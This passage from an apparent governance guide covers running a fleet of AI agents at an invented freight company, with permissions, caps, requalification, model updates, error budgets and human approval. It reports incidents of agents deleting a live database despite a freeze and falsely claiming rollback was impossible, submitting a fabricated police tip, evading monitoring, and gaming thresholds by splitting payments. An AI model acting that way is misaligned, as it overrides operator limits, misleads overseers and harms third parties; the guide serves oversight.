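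The company should test an agent on each kind of work and grant permission for each separately, even when the new work looks easier than what the agent is already allowed to do. Reid and colleagues describe the abilities of language models as "jagged", meaning strong in some areas and weak in others. A coding agent that repairs difficult faults may still write a careless promise to a customer.

Security engineers call the general rule least privilege: a person or program gets only the access its task requires. An essay on O'Reilly, a technology publisher's site, applies the rule to agents. Its author's company, Redpanda, sells software in this field, but the principles do not depend on the product. At the invented company they could work like this:

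- The payment agent can read bookings and create payment orders. It cannot add a payee or change a carrier's bank details.
- The coding agent's write access to a production system begins when an engineer assigns a repair. It ends when the repair closes or after two hours, whichever comes first.
- No agent can alter the payment logs. This refusal overrides any permission that someone grants later.
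- When the email assistant works for a dispatcher, it can read only what both of them may see. If the dispatcher handles Texas and the assistant has no access to profit margins, it can read Texas bookings without the margins.

The last rule matters because the easiest way to set up an assistant is to let it use its user's login. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating company agents, warns against treating user access and agent access as interchangeable. A dispatcher may have accumulated access over many years and have the judgement to leave most of it unused, but an assistant with the same login could put any information it can reach into an email.

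Each agent needs its own credential so that the company can trace and stop it. If the payment agent shares a key with 12 other agents, the bank's records cannot show which of them made a payment, and cancelling the key stops all 13. When busy, someone may leave a faulty agent running rather than stop the other 12. Copies of one agent can share a register entry, but each copy should get its own short-lived credential so that the log identifies which copy acted.

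Agents tend to accumulate permissions they don't need, because people complain only about missing ones. The officer can compare what each agent is allowed to do with what it has done. If the coding agent has write access to 40 systems and has written to only 14 of them in three months, its owner should have to justify its access to the other 26 or lose it. The agent will turn out to need some of these, such as a system that needs repair only at the end of the financial year. A quick way to request temporary access is better for those cases than leaving the permission in place.

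### A prohibition in the prompt

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. According to Lemkin's posts, reported by Fortune, the project was under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to the live systems. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then output a message that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

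The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete data in the production database. When the model output a destructive command, the software carried it out. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. With the databases separated, an agent working on the development copy cannot reach the production one, even if it ignores a freeze.

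According to the O'Reilly essay, a written prohibition can fail because an attacker's text overrides it, the software drops it from a long session, or the model invents a permission it does not have. Even a small failure rate makes a failure likely over enough occasions. Suppose a model follows "do not delete live data" 99.9% of the time, and a deletion would look like a convenient next step on 2,000 occasions a year. If those occasions are independent, the chance of at least one deletion is 86% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). The chance is zero if the agent's credential cannot delete live data and the agent has no other way to delete it.

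Other ways around an agent's permissions are common enough that testers should look for them. An engineer may have left a more powerful credential in a configuration file that the coding agent can read. An agent can also learn what is blocked by trying different actions and seeing which are refused, as the O'Reilly essay concedes. Some rules are also too vague for software to enforce. A bank can reject a payment to an unknown account, but no permission setting can determine whether a $150 waiting charge is fair.

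Prompts are therefore still useful for guiding the agent's judgement and for telling it about limits so that it wastes less time running into them. For any action the company could not tolerate even once, the officer should identify the software that blocks it. If the invented company wants a freeze during the holiday rush, it should switch off the coding agent's write access in the credential system for those two weeks. The agent's instructions can include the reason.

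### Limits on spending, run time and actions

Truck drivers work under limits that apply however well they drive. Under the rules in the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations*, a driver carrying goods may drive for up to 11 hours after 10 hours off duty, and only within 14 hours of coming on duty. The driver must also take a 30-minute break after eight hours of driving, and stop driving after 60 hours on duty in seven days or 70 in eight.

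Agents do not get tired, although Reid and colleagues note that models can lose track of a task as the text they work from grows longer. Speed is a better reason to limit agents. The payment agent normally makes about 286 payments a day. If a fault made it send a payment every two seconds, each for a different invoice and below the $5,000 limit, it would send $3.6 million in an hour at the average payment of $2,000. A cap of 60 payments an hour would stop it after two minutes, when it had sent $120,000.

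If the busiest hour of the past year had 50 payments, that cap would rarely interrupt legitimate work. But it would not stop an agent that pays the wrong carriers at its normal pace, and such an agent could misdirect half a million dollars before the next morning's check. A separate daily limit for each carrier would help if the misdirected payments all went to the same carrier.

Limits have to cover all copies of an agent together, because software can start a second copy in seconds. If ten copies of the payment agent each have their own cap of 60, the real limit is 600.

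A limit can also do damage if it cuts work off halfway. FMCSA lets drivers extend their day by up to two hours in adverse conditions, and the coding agent needs a similar allowance. If its two hours run out during a database change, the software should block new work but let the agent finish or reverse that change before closing its access.

### What monitoring and coaching achieved with drivers

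Limits do not correct bad habits. To correct them, many trucking companies install cameras that save a short video when a truck brakes or swerves sharply, and a manager reviews it with the driver. Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of Virginia Tech tested one such system at two companies for FMCSA's *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010). For the first four weeks, the cameras recorded events, but managers could not see the videos. For the next 13 weeks, a light in the cab flashed at each recording, and managers were supposed to coach the drivers.

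| | Carrier A (long-haul) | Carrier B (local) |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who completed the study | 36 | 41 |
| Events per 10,000 miles, before | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Events per 10,000 miles, during coaching | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Reduction | 38% | 52% |
| Severe events in all 17 weeks | 16 | 28 |

Severe events also fell, but there were too few to rule out chance. The larger problem is that Carrier B improved more while barely following the coaching plan. Its drivers returned 14 questionnaires after coaching sessions and reported watching the video in only one. Managers mostly sent reminders to everyone. Perhaps being watched was enough, or something unrelated changed, such as the weather. The study had no control group, so it cannot separate these explanations.

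*Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) reports a stronger test, run between 2012 and 2014. The researchers followed 315 vehicles at 20 sites belonging to a delivery company and an oil and gas services company. One group of sites got warning lights, then lights with coaching. A second group got the same two treatments in reverse order, and a control group got neither. The researchers measured whether a randomly chosen video showed seriously risky driving.

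Coaching with lights cut the odds of risky driving to about half the level predicted from the control group's trend (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.82). Lights alone had no clear effect (0.86, interval 0.51 to 1.43). The advantage over the control group persisted after the feedback stopped. Risky driving also fell in the control group, so a simple before-and-after study would have overstated the programme's effect.

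Bell and colleagues randomised only the oil and gas sites and measured risky behaviour rather than crashes. Still, their result suggests that much of the benefit comes from a person following up on the recording. Prompt coaching also seems to help. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022) reports on a Virginia Tech study in which coaching worked better when it took place within a week of the event. The average delays at Carriers A and B were 5.8 and 10.1 days.

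A system without video did less well. In *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's Advanced System Testing* (2016), speeding violations fell by 37% and seatbelt violations by 56% in the first two weeks of feedback, but the rate of safety-critical events did not fall. Drivers can improve on what a device counts without becoming safer. The supplier in Bell and colleagues' study had seen drivers learn to "drive softer" and set off fewer recordings, possibly while still using their phones. It countered this by adjusting the trigger's sensitivity from time to time. Bell and colleagues kept the trigger constant for their own measurements to avoid bias from those adjustments, so their results don't correct for drivers learning to drive softer.

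Agents can produce the same pattern. If the invented company counts only payments above $5,000 as warnings, an agent that splits a $6,000 invoice into two payments will appear to have improved. The officer should also check a random sample of ordinary payments.

### What coaching means for an agent

These trials tested people, so they cannot show that any particular correction works on software. A driver may remember an embarrassing video for years, but a warning during an agent's session usually has no effect on the next session unless the software saves it.

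For an agent, the equivalent of coaching is a change its owner makes after reading the log. Suppose the payment agent twice accepts a waiting charge that belongs to another shipment. The owner finds that the agent's mail search returns messages with similar shipment numbers, has a developer make the search match the whole number, and adds both invoices to the saved tests. Fixing the search is better than adding "check shipment numbers carefully" to the prompt because it removes the cause.

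A correction to an agent reaches every copy at once, and so does any new error it causes. Reid and colleagues note that models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of a prompt, so a sentence that fixes how the agent handles waiting charges might make it reject valid fuel charges. Even a one-line edit to the instructions should trigger the saved tests, with each case run several times.

### Restriction, suspension and return to work

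When corrections fail, the company needs to reduce what the agent can do, and it should agree on the steps in advance. For the invented payment agent, the company lowers the payment limit from $5,000 to $1,000 after three near misses in four weeks. It suspends the agent if there is another near miss before the owner has fixed the cause, or immediately if the agent pays the wrong carrier. Federal trucking rules in the eCFR also have a separate provision for disqualifying drivers who pose an imminent hazard.

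The lower limit gives the owner a reason to act. If 60% of payments are above $1,000, staff have to approve about 171 a day, which takes nearly six hours at two minutes each.

If an agent normally has one near miss every four weeks, it will have three or more in about 8% of four-week periods by chance, so a threshold of three would restrict a healthy agent about once a year. That is tolerable for an agent that moves money. For an agent that schedules meetings, the company might wait for five. The count should come from software logs of events such as blocked payments, because owners who know that near misses lead to restrictions may stop reporting them.

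Bringing a suspended agent back is a separate decision. eCFR's *Who is qualified to act as a SAP?* describes how a driver can return after breaking drug or alcohol rules. A substance abuse professional (SAP) evaluates the driver, recommends education or treatment, and later checks that the driver complied. The driver must then pass a test, but the employer still does not have to take the driver back. The employer also may not seek a second evaluation. A driver who returns must take at least six unannounced tests in the first 12 months. Under the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.309*, the employer cannot keep the driver on safety-sensitive work unless those tests take place.

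Requalification, which means testing an agent again before it returns to work, can follow the same order. A reviewer from outside the owner's team identifies the cause, the owner fixes it, and the reviewer reruns the failed case along with the full set of saved tests. An owner who dislikes the findings cannot pick another reviewer. The officer then decides whether the agent returns, probably at the $1,000 limit for the first four weeks. For the unannounced tests, the reviewer can add fake invoices to the agent's normal work while software holds back any resulting payment.

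An agent should also requalify when it has changed, even if nothing has gone wrong. The amount of testing should depend on the change. If the wording changes, the saved tests should be rerun. A new tool should be tested both alone and in combination with the old ones, since an agent that can both read and send mail can leak information that neither permission would expose alone. A new task should need fresh approval, much as a driver needs to pass a new licence test for a new vehicle group.

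### When agents fail together

Suspending one agent may leave the same fault running in dozens of others. This differs from taking a dangerous driver off the road, which removes most of the danger because other drivers have their own habits.

Suppose forty of the invented company's agents run on one model, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any week. If the failures are independent, five or more agents will fail in the same week about once in 20,000 weeks. If every failure comes from a fault in the shared model, all forty will fail together about once in 100 weeks. Both cases average 0.4 failures a week, but with the shared fault, the company has a 65% chance that all forty agents will fail in the same week at least once in two years.

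Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. Agents on the same model have different tools and tasks, so a fault in reading dates might affect invoices but not software repairs. Drivers are not fully independent either, since an ice storm or an impossible delivery schedule affects many of them at once. But a supplier's update can change every agent overnight, which never happens to the drivers a fleet safety manager oversees.

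The officer should plan for losing a whole group of agents at once, as well as for individual failures. A second payment agent that uses the same model as the first is a poor backup, and an agent checking the work of another that uses the same model may make the same mistake. A model from a different lab is a better backup if the company has already tested it, but the two models could still share a weakness, or both agents could fail because they read the same faulty booking data.

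Spreading the forty agents across four models would limit a fault in any one model to about ten agents, but the company would have four sets of updates to test. Most companies would do better to keep a tested alternative model for the high-tier agents only, and to make sure staff can do the work by hand for a few days.

### A model update at the invented company

The supplier announces that it will retire the model behind those forty agents in 60 days and offers a newer one. Four of the agents are in the high tier, including the payment agent. Ten are medium and 26 are low, including the email assistant.

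The company first sets each agent's software to request an exact model version, where the supplier offers one, rather than the latest. The officer also asks owners to postpone other changes, because a fault would be harder to trace if an agent's prompt and model changed in the same week.

Repeating the full first-approval review would take 60 hours for each high-tier agent, eight for each medium one and one for each low one. That comes to 346 hours, nearly the whole notice period for one person. Much of that work is unnecessary because limits in ordinary code stay the same when the model changes. If the retests take 20 hours for each high-tier agent, three for each medium one and half an hour for each low one, they total 123 hours, which two people can finish in the first 20 days.

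Both models process the same 300 saved invoices. The old one handles 291 correctly and the new one 294. The totals don't show that the new model fixes eight of the old errors but introduces five new ones. In three of the five, it pays an unexplained charge that the old model had referred to staff. The owner changes the software so that any charge missing from the booking goes to a person, and the reviewer runs the tests again.

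The release then goes in stages, with staff checking every payment the new model makes in the first two.

| Days | Payments on the new model | Other agents that switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | None; testing only | None |
| 21–30 | 5%, about 143 in total | Five low-tier agents |
| 31–44 | 25%, about 1,000 in total | The remaining low-tier agents and the medium-tier ones |
| 45–60 | All | The other three high-tier agents |

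A fault that affects 1% of payments has a 76% chance of appearing in the first 143 payments and will almost certainly appear by day 44. A fault that affects one payment in 1,000 has about a one-in-three chance of not appearing in either stage. Staged release therefore limits the damage from common faults but can miss rare ones, so the caps and daily checks have to stay in place afterwards.

The company decides beforehand that it will roll back to the old version if any payment goes to the wrong carrier or if the number of payments that staff correct doubles. Rolling back does not recover money already sent. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the company also has to restore the earlier notes, because the old version may otherwise read mistakes that the new one saved. After day 60 the old version no longer exists, and the company has to fall back on the alternative model or payment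 by hand. The schedule therefore leaves 16 days between the new version's full release and the old version's retirement.

Freezing a version also has risks. An old version may contain a security weakness that the new one fixes, and a company that waits until the last week of every notice period will have no time to roll back.

A company cannot freeze some agents at a fixed version. Its coding agent may be a rented product that the supplier updates without notice, as happened to users of Anthropic's coding agent in spring 2026. The company can then run a small set of saved repairs every morning in a copy of its systems and withhold the agent's write access for the day if the results drop sharply. It can also ask for advance notice of updates in the contract. If the supplier refuses, the officer has a good reason to give that agent fewer permissions.

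### Retiring an agent

Companies have much less incentive to remove an agent than to launch one. Sure lists decommissioning, access reviews and model updates among the duties of running agents. An agent that nobody uses can still hold a working credential, and its owner may have left the company.

Suppose the invented company replaces its payment agent. It first stops new invoices from reaching the old agent and lets it finish or hand over the payments in progress. The company then cancels the agent's credential, removes any schedule that could restart it, and closes the supplier's access to company data. The register lists the other agents that relied on the old one. One of them might use the old agent's payment records to produce the weekly cash forecast, which would become wrong without any obvious sign unless that agent had a new source.

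The company should keep rejecting and logging attempts to use the old credential. If one occurs a week later, a forgotten copy of the agent is still running or somebody has built a process that depends on the credential. The company should also keep the agent's file and logs after retiring the agent, because a carrier may dispute a payment long afterwards. Trucking companies keep a former driver's file for three years, which is a reasonable starting point unless tax law or a contract requires longer.

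## Measuring how safely the fleet runs

A rule that restricts an agent after three near misses works only if somebody counts them. The officer needs a few numbers for the whole fleet, and each should lead to a decision. Seven numbers are enough for the invented freight company.

| Measure | Formula | Data source | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches per 10,000 actions | Breaches ÷ actions × 10,000 | Agent logs compared with permissions; staff reviews | Whether to restrict agents or freeze changes |
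| Near misses | Number in four weeks, split by whether a control or luck prevented harm | Logs of blocked actions; staff reports | Where to add a control |
| Loss per period | Unrecovered money + repairs + compensation | Finance records | How much to spend on prevention |
| Time to detection | Time the company learned of the breach − time it began | Agent logs; incident records | Which logs to check more often |
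| Time to stop | Time of the last harmful action − time of detection | Agent logs; timed drills | Whether the means of stopping agents need work |
| Share of agents registered | Registered agents ÷ estimated total | Register; searches of credentials and bills | Whether to search again |
| Overdue requalifications | Agents working past their retest date, by risk tier | Register | Which credentials to let lapse |

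Some near misses are also breaches. If the software refuses a $6,000 payment order, the company has had a near miss but no breach, because no payment took place, and the refusal is evidence that the limit works. If the agent pays a carrier it had no authority to pay, and the money bounces back from a closed account, the event is both a breach and a near miss, and it suggests that a control is missing. The company should never add the two counts together, because events like this would be counted twice.

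The officer should also record the amount lost before any recovery. If the bank returns a misdirected payment of $40,000, the company has lost almost nothing, but the same fault could cost it the full amount next time.

The share of agents registered depends on the total number of agents, which nobody knows for certain. After two searches, the invented company had found 260 agents and the estimated total was 280, so a register of those 260 would have covered 93% of the estimate. The company eventually found 300 agents, and the same register would have covered 87% of them. The measure may fall only because the company has searched harder.

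Test results can't replace these measures. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six models had lower success rates in the tests. The models' guesses about a test's purpose may explain the gap. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. A company can't assume that its own tests will also make agents look worse than they are in real use.

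### Denominators and severity

Suppose the invented company records 90 breaches in four weeks, or 0.9 per 10,000 actions. In the next four weeks the coding agent starts reading many more files, and the fleet's total rises from 1,000,000 actions to 1,500,000. If there are 90 breaches again, the rate falls to 0.6, although the company is no safer. The rate falls because the total now includes many more actions that gave the agents few chances to do damage. Calculating a separate rate for the 20,000 high-consequence actions avoids this.

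Google's *Embracing Risk* describes a milder version of the problem. Google's engineers usually measure the share of requests that succeed instead of the minutes a service is up, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always running. A failed sign-up matters more than a failed background check for new email, but they find the overall success rate a reasonable approximation in many cases. It's a worse approximation for agents, since one action may read a file and the next may pay an invoice.

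Published rates need the same care. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. In a public dataset, 1.9% of sessions contained severe "monitor evasion", where the agent weakened the monitoring or review of its work without permission. If every session had 200 actions and each affected session had one such event, the rate would be about one per 10,000 actions, which sounds far less worrying. Among Transluce's own sessions, 0.0% contained severe monitor evasion. The users, tasks and models probably differed, so neither figure would be a safe forecast for a freight company.

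The company also needs a written definition of a serious breach before it starts counting. Zhang called a case severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had significant consequences, such as a destructive action that is hard to reverse. The company can then give serious breaches more weight, but the weight it chooses can determine whether the total rises or falls. Suppose it has 80 minor breaches in one period, then 40 minor and four serious ones in the next. The plain count falls from 80 to 44. The weighted total falls to 60 if a serious breach counts as five minor ones, stays at 80 if it counts as ten, and rises to 120 if it counts as 20. The officer should fix the weights in advance and always report the minor and serious counts next to the total.

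### Objectives, budgets and burn rate

A service level objective sets a limit on the breach rate. If the invented company sets an objective that 99.99% of its 1,000,000 actions every four weeks be free of breaches, its error budget for that period is (1 − 0.9999) × 1,000,000, or 100 breaches.

The burn rate measures how fast the company is using that budget. It is the share of the budget used divided by the share of the period that has passed. A burn rate of 1 would use up the budget exactly at the end of the four weeks. If the fleet has 30 breaches in the first two days, it has used 30% of the budget in 7.1% of the period, so the burn rate is about 4.2. At that pace, the budget will run out on the seventh day.

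Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A fleet that just meets its objective would average about seven breaches in two days. If breaches were independent, the chance of 30 or more in that time would be less than one in a billion. A single fault may well have caused most of these breaches.

Slow burns are harder to detect. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) describes a hypothetical service that is allowed to fail 0.1% of requests and starts failing 0.15%, a burn rate of 1.5. An alert reaches the engineers after about five days. They spend two weeks fixing the wrong cause, and the 30-day budget runs out on day 20. At the invented company, the same burn rate would produce about 11 breaches in two days instead of seven. A fleet that just met its objective would have 11 or more in about one of every nine two-day periods, so an alert at that level would often be false. Over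 two weeks, the burn would produce 75 breaches instead of 50, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The company therefore needs a short window to catch sudden faults and a long one to catch slow ones.

Setting the objective is a business decision. Google warns that one more step in reliability can cost 100 times as much as the last, and suggests comparing the cost with the value gained. If a minor breach costs the freight company $50 to fix, moving from 99.99% to 99.999% would prevent up to 90 breaches and save up to $4,500 every four weeks, so the improvement isn't worth making if it costs more than that.

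Budgets work poorly for single agents. The carrier-payment agent makes 8,000 payments every four weeks, so an objective of 99.99% would allow it 0.8 breaches in that time, and a single breach would exceed the budget. The company should apply the budget to the whole fleet or to large groups of agents, such as those that share a model.

### What happens when the budget is spent

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is Google's sample policy for a fictitious online game. Once the service has overspent its budget for the previous four weeks, the team must halt all changes and releases, except the most urgent fixes and security fixes, until the service is back within its objective. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must write a postmortem, an analysis of what went wrong, with at least one top-priority fix. At the invented company, any single fault that caused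 more than 20 breaches would require a postmortem.

Tipton and Bramley's policy is more lenient. Engineers block releases only if the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause. If half of all requests fail for an hour, that uses about 70% of such a budget, and ordinary background errors use the rest. Even then, releases can continue if the engineers know what happened and don't expect it to recur.

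A company running agents should be stricter than this, because it may know that a model tends to accept false waiting charges without being able to change the model. The freeze should stay until the company has tested a fix or set a limit that contains the fault.

A freeze on changes also does less for agents than for ordinary software. Thurgood's policy attributes about 70% of outages to changes, so halting them removes the largest cause. But agents can get worse even when the company has changed nothing, because a supplier has edited the product or an attacker has found a way in. An existing fault also continues during the freeze, and at the invented company it would keep causing 15 breaches a day.

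The company therefore has to restrict the agents responsible as well, as Telukunta and colleagues propose. They count invented actions, breaches of scope or policy, and cost overruns against the budget, along with conventional failures. The invented company could turn the idea into rules like these:

| State of the budget | Response |
|---|---|
| Burn rate above 4 over two days | Owners lower the limits of the agents responsible that day |
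| Burn rate above 1.5 over two weeks | Those agents get no new tools or permissions |
| Budget spent | No new agents, tools or wider limits anywhere, apart from fixes; a person approves high-consequence actions by the agents responsible |

The last rule also affects owners whose agents did nothing wrong. Thurgood's policy lets a team keep working on new features if another team's service caused the outage and that other team has frozen its own releases. The freight company could limit a freeze to one group of agents if it's confident the cause is in that group. Either way, someone other than the agents' owners should decide when to lift the freeze. Google notes that the system depends on the reliability team having the authority to stop launches.

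### Grave harms need their own trigger

If the coding agent deleted the live bookings database, that would count as one of the 100 breaches the budget allows. The burn rate would hardly change, even though the company could no longer take bookings.

Google draws a similar contrast between two faults in a contacts app. One stops some profile pictures from loading, and the other shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Engineers would work to fix the pictures quickly, but for the leak, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down while they investigate.

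An error budget also lets developers take more risks in exchange for faster improvement, as long as some of the budget remains. A freight company can reasonably accept 100 small breaches for this purpose if each is easy to correct, but it could hardly ask its customers to accept one leaked customer list every four weeks. Error budgets also don't suit very rare events, because the company has no rate to manage when a harm happens once in several years.

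The invented company keeps a short list of grave harms: loss of live data, payment to the wrong carrier, and disclosure of one customer's data to another. After the first confirmed case, the company suspends the agent and any others likely to share the fault, however much of the budget remains. If a control blocks an attempt, the company investigates but doesn't automatically suspend the agent.

When a company sets a trigger that responds to a single event, it decides in advance what to do the first time that event happens. It isn't promising that the event will never happen, or spending without limit to prevent it, so the trigger doesn't conflict with Google's argument that 100% reliability is the wrong target for most services. The list of such events has to stay short, though. With 40 kinds of event on it, each happening once every two years, the company would suspend agents 20 times a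 year, and staff would start to treat suspensions as routine.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose none of the 20,000 high-consequence actions in a four-week period causes a serious failure. The 3/n rule for test invoices applies here too, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 20,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − 3/20,000)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A company with that rate would average three serious failures every four weeks, or 39 a year.

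A year with no failures lowers the limit to about three failures a year. By then, however, the company will probably have replaced some of its models, and the earlier months are weaker evidence about the new ones.

Small changes in small counts also mean little. Suppose a fleet has one serious failure in the first half of the year and three in the second. Even if the underlying rate hadn't changed, there would be a 31% chance of three or more of the four failures falling in the second half. The officer should investigate each of those three failures, but shouldn't present them to the board as a trend.

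The calculation assumes the actions are independent. Agents on the same model can fail together, so 20,000 actions may provide much less evidence than 20,000 independent ones would. Four weeks without a failure may only mean that the situation that triggers a shared fault hasn't come up.

The rule also assumes that the company would have noticed any failure. If monitoring catches only half of failures, the upper limit doubles to 6 in 20,000. Telukunta and colleagues had the same problem when they applied the rule to 35 companies' agents. They found no public evidence of controls on how the agents affect one another, and concluded that fewer than 8.6% of such deployments have those controls. Because they counted missing evidence as a missing control, their limit describes what companies disclose more than what they do.

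Monitoring can fail without any sign. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a working agent system, describes 67 checks that produced no alerts for months because they were running on empty text. The remedy was to plant violations and see whether the checks caught them. If the invented company plants 20 violations and its monitoring finds 16, the measured detection rate is 80%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

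Reviewing a random sample of actions can rule out common faults but not rare ones. If staff check 500 of the 20,000 high-consequence actions and find nothing wrong, the failure rate could still be 0.6%, or about 120 serious failures.

### Time to detection and the Philadelphia tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model claimed in its message to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

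Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28. The time to detection was 72 days. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on October 7, and published its report on October 9. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The evidence had been in the log since July, so the delay was in finding it. A company can log every action and still have a long time to detection if nobody searches the logs for the right thing.

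Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A check based on that list might well have passed the tip, yet Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classes it with sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted. A company that counts only violations of written rules will miss such actions, so its reviewers need a category for actions that no rule prohibits but that nobody would have approved.

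Anthropic couldn't have relied on a complaint either. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. It turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

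A similar delay could be expensive at the freight company. A fault that misdirects 1% of the payment agent's payments would send about $5,700 a day to the wrong carriers. If the daily checks missed it for 72 days, the total would reach about $410,000.

Averages of detection times can mislead. Suppose the company finds nine breaches after an hour each and a tenth after 72 days. The mean is about seven days and the median is one hour, and neither gives a fair picture. The officer should report the median together with the longest time. Managers should welcome a thorough search of old logs even though it will make this measure look worse, because breaches that nobody has found have no detection time to count.

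Time to stop is measured from the moment a problem is detected, and it includes the minutes people spend deciding. Real cases will be few, so most of the data has to come from drills. Telukunta and colleagues propose running drills every quarter and recording the times.

### When people stop reporting

Software can log a blocked payment automatically, but the company may learn of a wrong promise in an email only if an employee reports it.

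A target for few incidents discourages staff from reporting near misses. Suppose the company ties owners' bonuses to having fewer than five reported near misses a quarter, and reports fall from 20 to four. The agents may have improved, or staff may be reporting fewer of the near misses they see. The officer can check the reports against a count that owners don't control, such as the number of payments the software blocks. If that number hasn't fallen, staff are probably reporting less.

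Thurgood's policy states that it is not meant to punish teams for missing their objectives. It also covers miscategorized errors. A team must work on reliability if errors that should have counted against the budget did not, and it may continue with new features if the errors that put it over budget affected no users. Agents need such a rule even more than web services do. Google can measure uptime neutrally with its monitoring system, but someone has to judge whether an agent exceeded its authority, and an owner with 99 breaches already recorded has every reason to dispute the next two.

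Someone outside the owner's team should therefore classify the events, and a second person should reclassify a sample without seeing the first person's answers. If the company wants targets for its managers, it can base them on how quickly staff report a problem, how many planted breaches staff find and how many fixes are overdue, because a manager can't easily meet those targets by hiding incidents.

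### Proposals for agent service levels

Several researchers have proposed service levels designed for agents. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) presents a computer language for writing service level agreements, contracts in which a supplier promises a customer a certain quality of service. Each promise sets a threshold for a metric, such as a wait of under one second for the first word of a reply, averaged over the last ten messages. The language can record how uncertain a measurement is, and it can compare one time window with the next so that a customer could detect an agent that is getting slower or less accurate.

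Jouneaux and Cabot have built software that checks whether an agreement is correctly written. They discussed their list of qualities with partners in a research project, but describe it as only partially validated in real agent systems and plan a more formal trial. Users can't yet add their own metrics, so the freight company couldn't include a limit on payments to unknown carriers.

A year later, *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) still treats such contracts as an open research problem. Ordinary service contracts cover things like availability, delay and error rates. An agent contract would also have to specify how much uncertainty the customer accepts, how much of the agent's work someone validates, how to divide the allowed time between reasoning and tool calls, and how to cap the cost when an agent retries or delegates. The cost cap is the easiest of these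 for a company to demand now, because it can check the bill.

Other proposals use the budget inside the company. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer services, describes software that allows an agent's proposed repair only if conditions on delay, the error budget, the possible extent of the damage and the health of connected systems all hold. The invented company could use such a check to hold back the coding agent's non-urgent repairs once the budget is used up.

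Nobody has shown that budgets that control autonomy reduce harm. Telukunta and colleagues write that they have run the mechanisms behind their principles on large companies' platforms, but they give no results. Their three studies classify public incidents, software tools and published deployments, and none compares a fleet that used such a budget with one that didn't.

A company can at least test how its own rules would work. Tipton and Bramley advise testing an escalation policy on hypothetical scenarios before adopting it. The invented company can also replay three months of its logs and count how often each rule would have restricted an agent. If a rule would have done so every week, either the objective is too strict or the fleet is less safe than anyone thought, and examining the breaches should show which.

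## Human approval, monitoring and on-call staffing

The invented freight company's 300 agents take about 25 actions a minute, day and night. Staff can approve an action before it happens, supervise an agent while it works, or review a sample of its actions afterwards. Time spent on one of these leaves less for the others, so the officer has to assign staff where they prevent the most harm.

### Which actions need which kind of attention

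| Use of attention | Suits | Invented examples |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | Rare actions that are hard to reverse, with faults that a person can see in a few minutes | A payment above $5,000; a deletion of live data |
| Supervision during the run | Long tasks in which harm builds up and someone can still stop it | A repair to the bookings database; the first day on a new model |
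| Sampled review afterwards | Frequent actions that are cheap to correct | Updates to booking notes; internal reports |

A human can approve an agent's actions before it takes them (human in the loop) or supervise the agent as it works and step in if needed (human on the loop). Some commercial agents have both controls built in. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

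Many actions don't fit the table neatly. For example, a payment of $1,800 is hard to reverse, but the company makes hundreds like it every day. If the software holds the day's payment orders until 4 p.m., staff can cancel a wrong one before then, and few carriers will mind waiting a few hours.

People who monitor agents also need the power to act on what they find. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. For example, a night clerk might have to watch the payment agent without being able to suspend it.

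### The approval load

If a person spends three minutes reviewing each of the 20,000 high-consequence actions, approval takes 1,000 hours every four weeks, which is the work of about 6.7 full-time reviewers at 150 hours each. Reviewing only the riskiest 2,000 takes 100 hours, or five hours per working day. Four people could share that, with 25 requests each a day.

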